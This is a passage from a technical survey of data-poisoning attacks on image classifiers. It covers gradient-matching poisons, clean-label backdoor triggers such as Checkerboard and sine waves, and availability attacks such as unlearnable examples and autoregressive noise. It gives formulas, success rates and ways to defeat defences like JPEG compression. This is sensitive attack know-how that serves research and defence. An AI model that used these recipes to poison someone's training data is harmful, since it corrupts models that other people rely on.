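2. Compute the gradient of the poisons' loss with respect to their pixels twice, once with parameters θ and once with θ′.
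3. Subtract the second gradient from the first, move the pixels in the resulting direction and clip them to the bound.

The method works because a difference over a small step approximates a derivative. When the parameters change by −αg_adv, the pixel gradient changes by approximately −αMᵀg_adv, so the subtraction in the third step gives approximately αMᵀg_adv. For example, the loss ½(θx − 1)², with one parameter θ and one pixel x, has mixed second derivative 2θx − 1, which is 3 at θ = 1 and x = 2. With x fixed at 2, the pixel gradient, θ(θx − 1), is 1 at θ = 1 and 1.003002 at θ = 1.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives 3.002, close to the exact value of 3.

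The subtraction changes the pixels to lower the poisons' loss at θ′ relative to their loss at θ. Training on the poisons then tends to move the parameters towards θ′, where the network is closer to making the desired mistake.

#### How much time it saves

Zheng and Li timed one update on one surrogate and compared it with MetaPoison on the same graphics processor:

| Network | Poisons | MetaPoison | First-order attack |
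|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 50 | 13.5 s | 9.3 s |
| Six-layer network | 500 | 25.4 s | 16.0 s |
| VGG-13 | 50 | 35.5 s | 22.3 s |
| VGG-13 | 500 | 71.7 s | 36.4 s |
| ResNet-20 | 50 | 48.6 s | 30.1 s |
| ResNet-20 | 500 | 95.4 s | 48.1 s |

The saving is about half for the larger networks with 500 poisons. But the attack keeps the most time-consuming part of MetaPoison's design: it uses eight surrogates and trains all of them further on the poisoned data after each update. At 48.1 seconds per update for each surrogate, the 60 updates that MetaPoison used would take about 6.4 hours. He et al. generated a complete set of poisons in less than three minutes with their version of gradient matching. The hardware and networks differed, but the gap is so large that avoiding retraining evidently saves far more time than avoiding second derivatives. The continued training does help, because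 the poisons must work at many sets of parameters instead of one.

#### Success rates and the target overlay

In the grey-box tests, Zheng and Li attacked three bird photographs per architecture, using altered dog photographs as poisons, and trained ten new victims for each bird photograph. The attack succeeded in 88 of 90 runs. When the victim's architecture differed from the surrogates', the attack succeeded in about 80% of runs, with rates from 73% to 93% depending on the pair of architectures.

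Zheng and Li's 97.8% success rate comes from ninety runs on at most nine target photographs, all of birds. The rate may be partly due to easy targets, and it is not directly comparable with gradient matching's 90%.

The poisons also contained a faint copy of the target. Zheng and Li rejected Poison Frogs' 30% overlay and MetaPoison's stronger recolouring, which had turned one dog green, as too visible. They used a 10% overlay and milder recolouring, along with pixel changes of up to 8/255 or 16/255. Even a 10% overlay can change a colour value by up to 25/255, so the total change from the original photograph may far exceed the stated bound. The results do not separate the effect of the overlay from that of the gradient method.

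A further experiment omitted the overlay. Zheng and Li altered airplane photographs to make the victim misclassify other airplanes, and adding a copy of the target would have worked against that goal. They doubled the pixel bound from 8/255 to 16/255, and 96.7% of runs succeeded. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen label. Still, the experiment shows that the method, unlike feature collision, can use poisons from the target's own class.

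#### Network traffic

Zheng and Li also attacked a classifier that identifies which application produced a piece of network traffic. The classifier treats the first 784 bytes of each sample as a 28 × 28 grey image, with one byte per pixel. The researchers used 20,000 training samples from ten applications and a small convolutional network. For each application, they chose ten target samples and altered training samples from the same application. They then trained ten new networks on the poisoned data.

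On average, between 8.3 and 10 of the ten targets received a wrong label, and accuracy on other traffic stayed above 80%. Only Skype and FaceTime had targets that kept their correct label. Zheng and Li suggest that video calls have distinctive features that are harder to disguise.

The attack could change each byte by up to 30% of its range, or about 76 levels. That bound comes from research on greyscale images and has no clear meaning for traffic. Changing a byte in a packet header or a compressed video stream may make the data invalid, and the experiment did not require the altered samples to remain valid traffic. The experiment therefore shows that the optimisation works on another kind of data, but not whether an attacker could send such poisons over a real network.

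### Later attacks

Gradient matching remains a standard test for defences, including *SAGE* in October 2026. Other researchers have not always matched the original success rates. When *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) ran the attack on CIFAR-10 to test a detector, 35 of 100 attempts succeeded. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends gradient matching to victims that use adversarial training. The attacker adversarially trains the surrogate, then aligns the gradients on it.

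The largest improvement at small budgets came from changing the base images. Attackers usually pick these at random, but some photographs are much easier to turn into effective poisons. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generate suitable base images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, they nudge the picture towards the poison class and, more weakly, towards a lower gradient-matching loss. They then apply ordinary gradient matching to the generated pictures and keep the poisons with the lowest loss.

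| Dataset and bound | Poisons | Gradient matching | With generated base images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 100 | 20% | 80% |

These rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten trials, but the generated images did better in every comparison. A hundred images are less than 0.01% of ImageNet, and one contributor to a scraped dataset might easily supply that many. The advantage was smaller when the victim used another architecture. With 50 poisons, the success rate on ResNet-34 rose from 20% to 37.5%.

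The perturbation bound is a weaker guarantee here because it limits the distance from a generated image, which can itself differ from any real photograph. Souri and colleagues therefore checked the labels by asking people to classify 500 generated base images and 500 natural CIFAR-10 images without telling them which were which. The participants gave the expected label to 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones. The generated images had not yet received their final pixel changes, so the test does not cover the finished poisons.

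To gain this extra strength, the attacker needs a diffusion model trained on all or much of the victim's dataset, and must generate many more pictures than the attack finally uses. Souri and colleagues list both requirements as limitations and ask whether a general-purpose image generator could work instead.

Another way to strengthen the attack is to use influence functions, which include the inverse Hessian that gradient matching leaves out. Rosser and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 images altered by Infusion, their influence-function method, also affect networks of other architectures. They compare Infusion with explicit examples, so it remains unclear whether the more elaborate calculation produces stronger clean-label poisons than gradient matching for the same amount of computation.

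## Clean-label backdoors with optimised and fixed triggers

Backdoor attacks, which use a trigger in place of a chosen target photograph, need very few poisons if the attacker can change labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of some CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them. The attack worked with about 75 poisons among 50,000 training images. They then added the pattern only to images from the attacker's chosen class and left their labels unchanged. Even with 1,250 poisons, a quarter of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

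### Why correct labels weaken the trigger

Training does little to associate a trigger with a class when the picture is already recognisable as that class, and a single training step shows how little. Suppose a network separates dogs from birds, and its final layer has a weight u for a feature that is 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the network gives to "dog". With the usual loss, −log p, a training step of size α on an image with the square and the label "dog" changes the weight to

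u + α(1 − p)

If the picture clearly shows a dog, p may be 0.99, and u rises by 0.01α. If it shows a bird mislabelled "dog", p may be 0.01, and u rises by 0.99α, which is 99 times as much.

The attacker can compensate with more poisons, but only up to a point. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had to poison about 70% of a CIFAR-10 class before this simple approach worked. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned an entire class, the model relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified every image of that class that lacked it. A more elaborate trigger may not help. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested two triggers that vary from image to image. With correct labels, both failed even when 80% of the target class was poisoned.

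### Optimised poisons and triggers

#### Weakening the image's content

Tsipras and colleagues made the poisons harder to classify by their content. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image x to increase the loss of a separately trained network:

x_adv = argmax over x′: L(x′, y, θ), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 300

The limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, on the 0–255 scale. A change spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can shift each colour value by about 5 levels. With 75 such poisons, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

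The researchers also checked whether the victim model had learned the trigger for the expected reason. Its loss on the poisoned images was low, but its loss on the same images without the trigger was high throughout training, so the model was classifying them mainly by the trigger.

Making the content unrecognisable works less well than changing it adversarially. A little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that when a poison has no clear content, the model can fit its label with only a weak association with the trigger. At test time, however, the trigger has to outweigh clear content, such as a picture of a bird. Adversarial changes add evidence for a wrong class, so the trigger must already outweigh contrary evidence during training.

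Data augmentation with random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Copying the trigger into all four corners solved this, and augmentation then raised the attack's success rate.

#### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses feature collision. The attacker pastes the trigger onto bird photographs, then alters dog photographs until their features resemble those of the bird photographs with the trigger. The attacker adds only the altered dog photographs to the training set, so the victim cannot see the trigger before the attacker uses it.

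Sleeper Agent does the same with gradient matching. It optimises the poisons so that their training gradient is close to the one that marked birds labelled "dog" would produce. The attack also works when the victim trains the model from scratch.

According to Zeng and colleagues, both attacks work on only one source class, in this case birds. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this as a drawback of most backdoors based on feature collision. If the poisons themselves carry the trigger, the trigger can work on images from any class.

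#### Optimising the trigger itself

Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier attacks need many poisons because their triggers are unrelated to the target class. Their attack, Narcissus, uses a surrogate model to compute a pattern that raises the surrogate's score for that class. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some loosely related public images, but no data from the victim's other classes. On TinyImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training data gave a success rate of 85.81%, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks.

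*Silent Killer* (2023) found that universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause a trained model to misclassify many different images, had limited success as clean-label triggers.

All these methods need a trained network, and most need a long optimisation. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed six optimised backdoor attacks, including Narcissus, Sleeper Agent and the method of Tsipras and colleagues. Making the poisons generally took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours on one graphics card.

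### Ramps and sine waves

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used triggers that require no model at all. For handwritten digits, which have a dark, nearly uniform background, they added a ramp that grows slightly brighter from left to right. A ramp was hard to detect in photographs of traffic signs, which have more texture, so they used a sine wave:

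v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here v(i, j) is the change to the pixel in row i and column j, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the picture, and Δ is their strength. With f = 6 and Δ = 20, the signal appears as six faint vertical bands.

The attack took almost no computation but needed many poisoned images. When the attacker's target digit was 4, poisoning 20% of the 4s gave a success rate of 23%, and poisoning 40% gave 69%. With 40% poisoned, a stronger ramp at test time raised the rate to 92%. Barni and colleagues estimate that attacks with wrong labels need about a tenth as many poisoned images.

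The attack on traffic signs poisoned 20% of the target class. Average success rates ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% with the strongest, depending on the target sign. Each average covers only the seven of the 15 other classes where the attack worked best, so the averages over all 15 must be lower.

Barni and colleagues chose their patterns by hand and left the search for the best one to later work.

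### The Checkerboard argument

Yang and colleagues propose a formula for choosing a fixed pattern. They reason that a pattern stands out most if it changes images in ways that natural images rarely vary.

Let natural images have covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each colour value varies and how closely the values vary together. The attacker adds a pattern δ with strength ε to every image. This moves the average image by εδ and leaves the covariance unchanged. To compare clean and triggered images along some direction w, Yang and colleagues use the Fisher discriminant ratio, the squared distance between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances:

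(ε w·δ)² / (2wᵀΣw)

For the direction that separates them best, the ratio is

(ε²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The attacker therefore wants the pattern that maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, with every entry of δ between −1 and 1.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The pattern (1, 1) brightens both, giving δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05. The pattern (1, −1) brightens one and darkens the other, giving 2/0.1 = 20. Both patterns change each pixel by the same amount, but the second stands out 19 times as much by this measure because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness.

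#### The smoothness assumption

Calculating Σ would require the victim's images. Yang and colleagues replace it with two assumptions. The pattern must be the same in all three colour channels, so that it changes brightness only. They also assume that natural images are locally smooth, meaning that each pixel tends to resemble its neighbours above, below, left and right. The quantity to maximise becomes

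λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, and λ and β are positive constants.

Since every value lies between −1 and 1, no squared difference can exceed 4 and no squared value can exceed 1. Only a checkerboard of single pixels and its negative reach both limits everywhere, so the solution is the same for any positive λ and β. To make a poison with a bound of 10/255, the attacker brightens every other pixel by 10 levels, darkens the rest by 10, and clips the result to the valid range.

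#### What the derivation does not prove

The derivation compares clean images with a collection in which every image has the trigger, whereas in the actual attack the victim may train on 20 poisons among 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only how the pattern is constructed, and that experiments are needed to show whether the model learns to associate the pattern with the target class.

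The pattern also depends on what counts as a neighbour. If diagonal neighbours also count, with more than about half the weight of the others, stripes score higher than a checkerboard.

Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, using 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255. They computed two of the patterns from the actual covariance of the training images:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
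|---|---|
| Random values, different in each colour channel | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Computed from CIFAR-10, colour channels free to differ | 10.23% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Computed from CIFAR-10, same in all colour channels | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The last two rows support the smoothness assumption. The pattern computed from real images resembled a checkerboard and worked almost as well.

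Other rows suggest that the Fisher ratio is an incomplete guide to what a network learns. Patterns whose colour channels can differ include every brightness pattern as a special case, so the best of them must score at least as high on the ratio as any brightness pattern. But the colour pattern that Yang and colleagues computed succeeded only 10.23% of the time. Their numerical search may have missed the best pattern, but restricting the pattern to brightness seems essential, and that restriction does not follow from the ratio. Horizontal and vertical stripes also score equally on square images, yet their success rates differed by more than 25 percentage points.

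### How well the checkerboard works

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on four datasets. CelebA-8 consists of photographs of faces in eight classes, and the ImageNet subset has 100 classes. The last column gives the best result of the seven other attacks they tested under the same bound and poison budget:

| Dataset | Poisons | Share of target class | Bound | Checkerboard | Best other attack |
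|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39% | 11.42% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% | 47.82% |
| ImageNet subset | 520 | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76% | 57.68% |

These figures are averages over five runs with one target class per dataset. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average was 93.04%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Unpoisoned models gave triggered images the attacker's label at most 5.2% of the time, so the effect came from poisoning rather than an existing weakness to the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a single poison gave a success rate of 74.41%.

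The ImageNet result requires much more control over the data. The attacker altered 520 of the 1,300 images in the target class, and with 460 the attack's success rate fell to 59.23%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking ImageNet to its larger images and richer textures. An outsider would struggle to control 40% of a class in a scraped dataset, since no website in Schwarzschild and colleagues' image search supplied nearly that much.

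Transformers were also harder to attack. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 35.77% on a small vision transformer and 50.23% on a compact one. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides to learn both the classes and the trigger. Consistent with this, the attack had a success rate of 79.21% on a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned on the poisoned ImageNet subset, close to its rates on the convolutional networks.

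#### Does a cheap trigger mean a weak attack?

Checkerboard was stronger than the optimised attacks in these tests. It also took less than 0.1 seconds to make a set of poisons, while the optimised attacks took minutes or hours.

The size of its lead depends on the poison budget. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, most of the other attacks almost never worked. Yang and colleagues also ran a comparison with 500 poisons, in which each competing attack used its own published settings:

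| Attack | Needs a trained model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | yes | 23.12% |
| Narcissus | yes | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent (one source class) | yes | 61.3% |
| Sine wave (Barni and colleagues) | no | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | no | 100% |

Even the hand-picked sine wave did better than these three optimised attacks, and about as well as the best of the newer ones. Fixed patterns can therefore be effective if the attacker can insert several hundred poisons. Checkerboard also works with a few dozen.

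The comparison with Narcissus is less certain. Zeng and colleagues reported a success rate of 85.81% for Narcissus at a budget of 0.05%, but in Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 it reached 0.53% at 0.04%. The datasets differed, and other settings may have too, but the gap is large enough that the ranking needs independent confirmation.

### Checkerboard against defences

Yang and colleagues tested 19 published defences on CIFAR-10 and most of them on the ImageNet subset. None reliably stopped the attack. Several looked for the wrong kind of evidence:

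- Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger that would cause a model to assign one class to everything. The checkerboard covers the whole image, and the model's anomaly score on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, well below the threshold of 2.
- Spectral Signatures looks for poisons that form a separate group in feature space. It found none of the poisons and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean images.
- PoisonSpot, a method designed for clean-label backdoors, tracks how each image influences training. It flagged 5% of the poisons and 74% of the clean images.
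- FT-SAM retrains the finished model on a small clean dataset. The trigger still worked 94.81% of the time.

Ordinary image processing was much more effective. A checkerboard of single pixels is the finest pattern an image can hold, and blurring and compression remove fine detail first. Saving images as JPEGs at quality 85 reduced the success rate to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and 0.16% on the ImageNet subset. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on the subset. At quality 95, however, the CIFAR-10 success rate was still 44.77%.

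An attacker who expects such processing can use a coarser pattern. Yang and colleagues switched to 2 × 2 blocks and raised the number of CIFAR-10 poisons from 20 to 100:

| Processing | Single pixels, 20 poisons | 2 × 2 blocks, 100 poisons | 2 × 2 blocks, trigger doubled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (σ = 1) | 0.67% | 70.84% | 99.84% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.64% | 47.54% | 98.44% |
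| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.85% | 3.10% | 52.67% |
| Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels | 1.18% | 15.30% | 72.64% |

They conclude that sensitivity to blurring is a trade-off for the attacker and not a fundamental defence. But the adapted attack needed five times as many poisons, and often a stronger trigger at test time. On the ImageNet subset it used 650 poisons, half of the target class. The attacker must also anticipate the preprocessing before releasing the poisons, so preprocessing that takes little compute still makes the attack harder.

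A filter designed to subtract the checkerboard worked less well than JPEG compression. The filter reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 50.04%, but doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 89.19%.

### What the attacker pays instead

Goldblum and colleagues classify backdoors as attacks on both training and testing. Checkerboard saves computation, but an attacker needs access to the test input to use it.

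An attacker who does have access can make the trigger stronger at test time than it was in the poisons, since the people who reviewed the training data may never see the test image. Increasing Checkerboard's strength by half at test time raised its success rate on the ImageNet subset from 83.76% to 98.14%. Similarly, when Tsipras and colleagues trained on a faint trigger and tested with a fully visible one, nearly every attack that had succeeded more than 20% of the time then succeeded almost always.

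Triggers also differ in the kind of access they require. Zeng and colleagues placed a version of their trigger on physical objects and report that the attack still worked. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel probably requires control of the digital file, because a camera would have to capture it in exact alignment with its own pixels, and even slight blurring would erase it.

Someone who can edit the file could also attempt an evasion attack, which requires no poisoning but usually involves using a surrogate model to compute a change for a particular image. After a successful backdoor attack, one fixed pattern works on almost any image, and the attacker never needs a model.

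### Choosing which images to poison

Attackers can also benefit from choosing base images that are less typical of their class. The content of these images is less predictive of the label, so choosing them has an effect similar to the adversarial changes used by Tsipras and colleagues, without altering the content.

Early selection methods trained a surrogate on the whole dataset and chose images that were difficult for it to classify. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists three common measures of difficulty: the loss on an image, the size of its gradient, and how often the network misclassifies it during training after classifying it correctly, known as forgetting. The gains can be modest. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which studies backdoor attacks generally,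 selection by forgetting raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 92.3%.

Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, avoid training a surrogate. They pass the images of the target class through a public pretrained network and give each image the score

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ d(x, xᵢ)

where x₁, …, x_k are the image's nearest neighbours within the class and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two images' features. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are those least like the rest of the class. Nguyen and colleagues used k = 50.

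They tested this on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with three existing triggers:

| Trigger | 250 random images | 1,000 random images | 250 selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 30.81% | 78.28% | 90.01% |
| Faint overlay | 28.94% | 44.26% | 47.68% |
| Sine wave | 50.28% | 78.45% | 81.65% |

For every trigger, 250 selected images worked better than 1,000 random ones, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. But the absolute success rates depend heavily on the set-up. With 500 random images, the sine-wave trigger reached 60.54% here, compared with 92.5% in Yang and colleagues' test.

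The gains were much smaller on traffic signs, which differ from the photographs used to train the public network. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 5% of the target class, the best selection by a pretrained network raised the sine wave's success rate from 47.63% to 54.85%. It raised the corner patch's rate from 5.72% to 10.37%, so the patch still rarely worked.

Yang and colleagues chose the images for Checkerboard at random. Selecting them deliberately might reduce the 520 poisons needed on the ImageNet subset, where the budget is the main obstacle, but they did not test this. Unusual images might also be more noticeable to a reviewer. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* criticises existing selection methods for ignoring how the choice of images interacts with the trigger and affects the chance of detection.

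## Lowering accuracy on all test data

An attacker who wants a classifier to do worse on everything also faces a bilevel problem, but the outer loss covers many images instead of one target:

maximise over Δ: (1/M) Σⱼ L(F(vⱼ, θ(Δ)), yⱼ)

Here v₁, …, v_M are the images of a validation set, which stands in for future test data, and yⱼ are their correct labels. As before, θ(Δ) is the result of training on the poisoned data. With 1,000 validation images, each gradient of the outer loss takes 1,000 forward and backward passes through the trained network instead of one. The attacker must still retrain after changing the poisons, and usually needs far more poisons, since a change that makes the network misclassify one bird may have almost no effect on other images. Altering all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images means choosing about 154 million colour values. MetaPoison added only a few percentage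 points of error when its developers tried it for this goal.

### Linear models

Full optimisation is feasible for linear classifiers because they are quick to retrain. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether attacks on these classifiers need it. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places each poison where the examples of one class are densest and gives it the label of another class. For example, a poison might look like a typical handwritten 4 but have the label "0". A linear classifier cannot fit both this poison and the many real 4s around it.

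The attack estimates density from the attacker's own n examples of the digit 4:

P(x_p) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x_p − xᵢ‖²/h)

where h is the average distance between two examples. This sum is large when the poison x_p is close to many 4s. To reduce the number of variables, the attacker builds the poison as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen 4s and adjusts only the weights, using gradient ascent. Fifteen weights were enough for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 colour values per image, the best number was 30. The calculation does not involve a classifier, so there is nothing to retrain.

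BetaPoisoning does not approximate the bilevel solution. In a two-dimensional example, the bilevel objective was highest far from the dense region that BetaPoisoning chooses. Cinà and colleagues nevertheless found its effect on accuracy comparable to that of the bilevel attacks, and sometimes larger when the classifier had weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights). They trained support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression on pairs of classes, with 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10. They repeated each test five times and present the accuracies as curves.

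The difference in running time was much clearer. These are the times needed to make enough poisons for 20% of the training set, with the stronger of two regularisation settings:

| Task | Classifier | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 0 | SVM | 123 s | 11 s |
| MNIST, 4 or 0 | Logistic regression | 261 s | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, frog or ship | SVM | 116 s | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, frog or ship | Logistic regression | 16,851 s | 9 s |

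BetaPoisoning is not a clean-label attack, because its labels contradict what the images show. A reviewer would correct or discard a typical 4 labelled "0". The experiments show that an attacker can avoid bilevel optimisation when the model is linear and the attacker can use wrong labels.

### Adversarial examples as training data

Attacks on deep networks can keep every label correct, but they usually alter the entire training set. They mostly suit data owners, such as social media companies, who want to make scraped copies of their data useless. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives an accuracy of 10%.

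Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, replaced the bilevel problem with an ordinary evasion attack. They trained one network on clean data, fixed its parameters θ*, and altered each training image to raise that network's loss:

maximise over δᵢ: L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ*), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Every image kept its original label. With 250 gradient steps per image, poisoning CIFAR-10 takes 12.5 million forward and backward passes, the same number as 250 epochs of training. But the attack needs no second derivatives and never updates the network, so a company can process new photographs as they arrive.

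New ResNet-18 networks trained on the altered images had an accuracy of 6.25%, compared with 94.56% after training on the unaltered images. Random noise within the same bound lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, and an earlier attack based on gradient matching lowered it to 53.67%. At a bound of 4/255, the adversarial examples lowered accuracy only to 40.14%.

On ImageNet, the untargeted version only lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. A variant that pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted version pushes images towards relatively few of the thousand classes, which makes the changes less useful for telling classes apart, so the victim model does not learn to use them.

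#### Why accuracy falls below chance

The trained networks classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only about 6% of the clean originals. Fowl and colleagues explain that the alterations contain real features of the wrong class. If the attacker adds faint cat features to a photograph of a dog and keeps the label "dog", the network learns to associate those features with dogs and then classifies unaltered photographs of cats as dogs.

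Two experiments support this explanation. When the attack shifted images of each class towards a chosen wrong class, the victim models tended to mistake clean images of that class for the same wrong class. Relabelling each altered image with the wrong class that the original network assigned to it raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. Relabelling is hard to use as a defence because the victim would need the attacker's network or the clean data to train a similar one.

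### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, a different team from MetaPoison's, changed images in the opposite direction. Their noise lowers the training loss, on the theory that a network has nothing to learn from an example it already classifies correctly. The algorithm starts with a randomly initialised network and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the network for a few steps on the altered images.
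2. Change each image, within 8/255 of the original, to lower the network's loss on it.

The procedure stops once the network classifies nearly all the altered images correctly. Both steps minimise the same loss, so the attacker does not have to differentiate through training.

The noise can be different for each image or the same for a whole class. On CIFAR-10, per-image noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.93%, and class-wise noise reduced it to 16.42%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, class-wise noise reduced accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

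Huang and colleagues also tried individual noise that raised the loss, and reported that it did not stop networks from learning. Fowl and colleagues found the opposite a few months later. They used 250 gradient steps instead of Huang's 20 and applied data augmentation while crafting the noise, which may explain some of the difference.

### The shortcut explanation

Oddly, perturbations can ruin training whether they raise the loss or lower it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what these perturbations have in common. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, giving each one its image's label. The classifier fitted 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial perturbations and 100% of the other four kinds tested, including error-minimising noise. On the clean images, a linear classifier reached only 49.9% accuracy.

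The perturbations thus give the network a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label on training data but not on test data. Shortcuts also occur naturally, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them.

Once a network has found a shortcut that makes it confident of an image's correct label, the gradient is close to zero, and the image's real content has little further influence on the parameters. For the same reason, an image of a clearly recognisable dog does little to teach a network a backdoor trigger.

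Here every class has its own kind of added pattern, and the test images have none. A clean-label backdoor also relies on an added pattern, but the attacker adds it to only one class of training images and then adds it again at test time.

Linear separability does not fully measure an attack's strength. Of the attacks tested, untargeted adversarial examples had the least separable perturbations but reduced accuracy the most, to 6.25%. They teach the victim to rely on features that also occur in clean images of other classes, so these features mislead it at test time, whereas a network that relies on a pattern missing from clean images can only guess.

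### Patterns made without a model

If a shortcut is enough to lower accuracy, the attacker shouldn't need a network to make one. Yu and colleagues tested this with synthetic patterns. They assigned each class to a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for each image. They turned the point into a picture by filling an 8 × 8 block of pixels with each coordinate, then scaled down the picture's pixel values and added it to the photograph.

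Without the blocks, the patterns were still separable, but random crops and flips during training made them ineffective. A shortcut must therefore be easy to learn and remain effective under data augmentation.

Yu and colleagues timed their method and two others on the same machine. The accuracies are for ResNet-18, which reaches about 95% on clean data:

| Method | Needs a network | Time for CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
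|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | yes | about 4,100 s | 6.25% |
| Error-minimising noise | yes | about 3,500 s | 19.93% |
| Synthetic blocks | no | under 3 s | 13.54% |

Synthetic blocks also took less than three seconds to generate for the ImageNet subset, where the other methods took more than seven hours. Models trained on the poisoned data had 11% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for models trained on clean data. The size limits differ because Yu and colleagues limited the total change to an image (equivalent to a typical change of 6 levels per colour value) instead of capping the change to each value at 8 levels.

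#### Class-wise random noise

An even simpler pattern is random noise, drawn once for each class and added to all its images. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) used this noise to lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.45%. The method was unreliable, since a VGG-19 trained on the same data reached 81.98%. A victim can also find the pattern by averaging the images of a class. Huang and colleagues found that stopping training early, at around the 15th epoch, avoided the effect of such noise.

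#### Autoregressive patterns

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues wanted patterns that differ between images but are still easy to learn. In their method, the images of a class share a rule for continuing a pattern. The attacker fills two rows and two columns with random numbers, then computes every other value as a weighted sum of the eight earlier values in a 3 × 3 window, using different weights for each class.

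A one-dimensional example shows why a network can learn this easily. Suppose the rule for dogs is that each value is the average of the previous two. Starting from 4 and 0, the pattern continues 2, 1, 1.5. A filter that computes ½a + ½b − c on three consecutive values a, b and c outputs zero everywhere on any dog pattern, whatever its starting values. If the rule for birds is c = 2b − a, the same starting values give 4, 0, −4, and the dog filter outputs 2 + 0 + 4 = 6. Convolutional networks consist largely of such filters, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand that identifies the patterns perfectly.

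Autoregressive patterns require no training data, network or graphics processor, and the same ten sets of rules worked on three datasets. They lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.62% to 11.75%. With all perturbations halved in size, accuracy was 14.28% with autoregressive patterns, 25.04% with adversarial examples and 48.07% with error-minimising noise. Patterns generated without optimisation can thus lower accuracy as much as optimised ones or more, at least when the victim trains from scratch in the ordinary way.

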